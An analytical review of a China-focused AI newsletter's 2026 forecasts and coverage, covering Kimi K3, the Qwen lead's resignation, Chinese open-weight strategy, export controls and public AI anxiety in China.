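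In mid-July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington. The headline of O'Brien's *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own DeepSeek moment* (2026) used Peng's phrase. Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* reported that the gap with the United States had narrowed to "a matter of weeks", far less than Epoch AI's four-month average for open-weight models. According to The Wire China (2026), K3 also set off a "regulatory storm" in the United States.

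The market reaction was smaller than in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the chipmaker TSMC fell 7% and SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 9%, but Nvidia fell only 1.2%. Chip shares had been dropping before the launch. The Chinese company Z.ai fell furthest, by almost 30%. Investors apparently saw K3 as a threat to Moonshot's Chinese competitors at least as much as to American ones.

K3 also complicates Peng's claim in the February comparison that the price gap between Chinese and American models was "structural". It cost $15 per million output tokens, according to Fortune (2026), against $0.87 for DeepSeek V4 and $50 for Anthropic's Fable. An expert quoted by Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) saw it as an attempt to stop Chinese models being seen as cheap alternatives. Demand was still so high that Moonshot ran out of computing power and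 stopped taking new subscriptions after three days, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

Peng was right that DeepSeek would not repeat its success with V4. If he also meant that no Chinese laboratory could cause a similar shock, Moonshot's K3 proved him wrong within five months, although share prices fell less. K3 came out of the same competition that made V4 easy to ignore, and Moonshot was the first rival Peng had listed.

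## From March 2026: Qwen's future, public anxiety and government policy

Days after forecasting DeepSeek V4, Peng wrote about the resignation of Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models. Lin resigned on 3 March 2026 and announced it on X the next morning in a seven-word post that gave no reason. Qwen mattered well beyond Alibaba. By Peng's figures, developers had downloaded its models more than 700 million times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and built over 180,000 variants of them.

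### Why Lin left

Peng says nobody had confirmed a single cause for Lin's resignation, and his explanation mixes several kinds of evidence. LatePost is his source for the date of the resignation letter and for the news that the resignation surprised Alibaba's leadership. He cites an unnamed source only on whether Lin had left yet, and that source was right according to Caixin's *In Profile* (2026), which gives Lin's last day as 7 March. Caixin's details need some caution because they come from an AI-generated summary accompanying the article, and the summary dates the resignation to 2025 in one place and 2024 in another.

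The reorganisation is the best-supported cause, though Peng cites only unnamed "media reports" for it. Alibaba planned separate teams for pre-training (the first and longest stage of training), post-training, text and multimodal work, which would have left Lin in charge of less.

Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, an English adaptation of reporting by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, describes the same plan and gives a better idea of why Lin would have objected. Since 2025 he had been trying to bring the language, image, video and code teams together to make training more efficient. His group proposed merging with Wan, another team in Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. The proposal failed, so the group built its own image model. Now Alibaba wanted to divide Qwen by function and merge the parts with other teams in the lab. Peng lists the overlap between Lin's group and those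 teams as a separate source of conflict, but it looks like part of the same dispute.

Peng also makes the old Qwen sound more unified than it was. He calls it "vertically integrated", but Cheng writes that it already had separate teams for pre-training and post-training. Lin stood to lose control over all of them.

Peng writes that Zhou Hao's arrival from Google DeepMind made things worse and that Lin "reportedly" did not accept the new arrangement easily. Peng states as fact that Zhou Hao would lead post-training research and report to Zhou Jingren, the head of Tongyi Lab. Cheng writes more cautiously that many employees expected this but that the formal role was still under discussion. By Caixin's account, Zhou Hao did take over post-training, as Peng had said he would.

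The accounts differ more over the staff meeting on 4 March. In Peng's version, the head of human resources ruled out Lin's return and said that the company puts no one on a pedestal. Cheng reports that there was no definite news from the meeting about Lin's future and that senior managers were still in close contact with him. Peng doesn't say how he learned this. Lin's departure three days after the meeting fits Peng's version better, but doesn't prove what the managers said.

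Both accounts describe a shortage of computing power. Cheng reports that employees asked why outside customers could easily buy capacity from Alibaba Cloud when Alibaba's own researchers could not get enough. Zhou Jingren blamed historical factors. Qwen's core team had slightly more than 100 people, while ByteDance's equivalent reportedly had close to 2,000. Peng infers that a smaller job would have given Lin access to fewer chips, and that Alibaba's promotion of its Qwen app would use up capacity that researchers wanted. Both inferences are plausible, but he has no figures for either.

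The pressure to earn money is also mostly Peng's inference. He writes that Alibaba's old targets for Qwen "could be" downloads and derivative models, and suggests that the company now expected it to support sales to businesses and consumers. Caixin's summary gives him some support, since it says Alibaba Cloud's shift towards products sometimes conflicted with basic research.

Peng identified the main pressures on Lin within a day, which is impressive. None of the accounts shows which of them made him resign.

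### Would Chinese laboratories keep giving models away?

Peng predicted that Alibaba would not switch to closed models immediately but would "almost certainly" invest less in open ones. He expected other Chinese laboratories to feel pressure to follow Alibaba, but predicted that DeepSeek would keep them from closing their models for as long as it kept giving its own away.

He argues that free models win goodwill but customers pay for access to closed ones, and he thinks this is why most American laboratories moved away from openness. The argument is weaker for Alibaba than for a company that sells only models because, as Cheng explains, businesses that adopt a free Qwen model sometimes also buy Alibaba's cloud services. It is hard to work out how much of that cloud revenue the free model brought in.

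It is also unclear how much depended on Lin. Peng calls him the face of China's open-source movement, but according to Caixin, Zhou Jingren had set the open-source strategy, and he was staying. Former team members gave Lin more credit, telling 36Kr that he and his predecessor, Zhou Chang, had pushed for openness early on.

The first forecast was right. Within two days of Lin's announcement, Alibaba had publicly repeated its commitment to open models.

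The second is much harder to judge. In April Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 in three versions and kept the flagship closed, according to the podcast Own Your Mind (2026). It later kept Qwen3.7-Max closed too. This looks like a retreat from February, when it released a Qwen3.5 model that *Qwen announces new open-weights flagship update* describes as an open-weight flagship. But a closed Qwen3.7-Max doesn't show that Peng was right, because Alibaba was already keeping some of its best models closed and giving others away. The podcast traces its closed flagships back to Qwen2-Max in June 2024, when Lin was running the team. A podcast is not the strongest source for this, but Cheng's article also refers to existing closed flagships that were under pressure from rivals.

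Peng had no figures for how many people and chips Alibaba assigns to its open models, which outsiders would need to judge its commitment to them. There are signs that Alibaba still cared about these models. Peng's September digest mentions a report that the American company Perplexity had built a local agent product on Qwen3.8, and in October Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, told Europeans that open source was their best opportunity in AI.

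The forecast about DeepSeek has held up so far. DeepSeek released V4 openly in April, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3 in July. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a paid service, it promised to publish the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026), and they were available by early December. Even Baidu, whose chief executive had been scornful of open source, gave away ERNIE 5.5.

This is what Peng expected, but DeepSeek may not be the reason. Moonshot was already releasing open models before Peng wrote, and K3, priced far above DeepSeek's models, attracted more paying customers than the company could serve. Moonshot may have found that openness was good for business.

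DeepSeek's position has also changed. Peng's argument depended on a "well-funded" DeepSeek that did not need to earn money quickly. By September it had reportedly hired underwriters for a share listing in Shanghai, at a valuation of about $74 billion, and in October it was raising money with Tencent's backing. Investors may well ask what DeepSeek gets in return for giving its models away, as Alibaba's managers were asking about Qwen.

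Peng's essay never mentions the Chinese government, a serious omission. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers had been predicting a crackdown since January 2025, yet "the open releases have kept coming". In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing had not decided how to balance the two.

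On 16 October, Beijing proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. They would apply when models containing restricted technology are deployed abroad, but not when they are accessed through a programming interface. This would favour closed models, because a company could keep selling foreigners access to a model on its own servers but would come under the controls if it let them download the model.

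The controls won't necessarily end open releases. Six days later, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). But if a lab needs the state's approval, the state can withdraw it even when the lab has strong commercial reasons to release its models openly.

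### AI anxiety

In mid-March, Peng published a post titled "AI Anxiety Is Spreading Among People in China". It opens with a KPMG survey of 47 countries, in which 69% of people in China said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans.

According to a second-hand account in StratNews Global, searches for "AI anxiety" on WeChat, China's main messaging app, rose sharply from mid-February and peaked at over 2 million on 10 March. The article connects the rise with excitement about OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks for its user. It credits Peng by name only for the point about optimism, so the search data may not be his. The data measures interest in the phrase, and presumably some people searched for it because they were anxious and others because they had seen it trending and wanted to know what it meant.

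The survey doesn't show that people in China were relaxed about AI before March, because someone can expect AI to benefit the country and still fear for their own job. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* similarly argues from history that, among people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, optimism and fear can look identical to an outsider. The magazine also cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which supports the contrast Peng starts from: more than 85% of Chinese respondents considered AI more beneficial than harmful, against less than 45% of Americans.

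"Spreading" reasonably describes what was happening, if readers don't take it to mean that fear had replaced enthusiasm. Sixth Tone, an English-language outlet in Shanghai, cites a survey in which only 3.5% of respondents felt simply worried. The broader mood was anticipation mixed with unease. Some people installed a new AI tool because they were afraid of losing their job or status, then panicked and removed it.

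According to StratNews Global, much of the anxiety is about falling behind other people who use AI. Matt Sheehan, who writes about Chinese AI policy, is more concerned with people losing their jobs to it. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, he traces a change in official thinking to a brief online uproar over robotaxis in Wuhan. Several influential people in China's AI policy community independently told him that the uproar had made officials take job losses, and public fear of them, more seriously. He admits that the officials' reaction seems out of proportion. He thinks it makes more sense if, as he had heard, drivers were organising a strike, because collective action over economic harm tends to get the Communist Party's attention.

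This is stronger evidence about policy than a search index, though it depends on private conversations that readers can't check. It also explains why the mood matters, since drivers who expect to lose their income may stop work, while someone worried about missing the latest tool may just buy a course.

The job fears had a basis. *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026) describes a Beijing programmer whose boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later, the company laid him off along with about 160 colleagues.

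Peng noticed the change in mood early. Semafor was still presenting it as a striking development in July, four months after his post.

### Policy and safety coverage

Recode China AI's early policy coverage was mainly about US policy. It included the chip restrictions of late 2024, the US framework for AI exports of January 2025, and the addition of Zhipu to a trade blacklist the same month. After the listing, suppliers needed a US government licence to sell Zhipu American technology.

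Chinese regulation is much less visible. None of Peng's twelve titles from January to June 2025 or four from February and March 2026 is about China's AI rules, the labelling of AI-generated content or safety research. The closest is the post about Song-Chun Zhu's warning, but its subtitle is about what Zhu called a "cognitive bias" in how China talks about AI.

These sixteen titles suggest that when Peng wrote about a single subject, he chose company news and new models more often than rules or safety. They don't show that he ignored Chinese rules or safety. They are less than a tenth of the issues he had published by spring 2026, and titles leave out much of what an issue covers, especially in a digest, where a short item on regulation would rarely make the headline.

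The autumn 2026 digests have a regular policy heading. In October, Peng's digest covered the first American fine under rules on investment abroad, imposed over a Chinese robotics deal. It also mentioned a hack of South Korean banks in which the attackers reportedly used a Chinese AI agent tool. The hack is a practical safety issue, but it gets only a line or two. The October digest came out five days before Beijing proposed its export controls, so it couldn't have included them.

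One of the September digest's three lead stories covers a new accusation from Anthropic that three Chinese laboratories had routed millions of user queries through Claude to collect training data. The story is more balanced than Peng's March essay, which left out most of the American companies' case. It includes Washington's support for the accusation, Beijing's denial and the timing, two weeks before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi. It never names the three laboratories, though the stories it links to identify them as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

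### The newsletter since April 2026

Recode China AI was still active in October 2026 and had its own web address, recodechinaai.com. Apart from the two autumn digests, its output from April to December is hard to establish. Peng may have kept writing long essays between them.

The digests focus far more on money than his essays from early 2026 did. All three lead stories in October were about fundraising: DeepSeek's new round, more than $500 million for Manus after its split from Meta, and a planned share listing for the video company Kling. In September the digest called IPOs "the week's real story" in funding, and one of its lead stories was about the chipmaker Enflame, whose shares rose 188% on their first day in Shanghai. This is partly because Chinese AI companies were rushing to raise money.

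The September lead on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash shows how a digest can lose explanation and consistency. It gives the essential numbers, 552 billion parameters with as few as 8 to 16 billion active, but doesn't explain how DeepSeek made the model so sparse. It calls V4.1-Flash a "flagship", but further down describes it as the smallest model in its family. The lead also states as fact that the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on a test of command-line work, while the later item presents the benchmark wins as DeepSeek's own claims.

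The same item mentions that V4.1-Flash can understand images. In March, Peng expected V4 to handle images, so part of that forecast came true about six months late. The digest doesn't refer back to the forecast.
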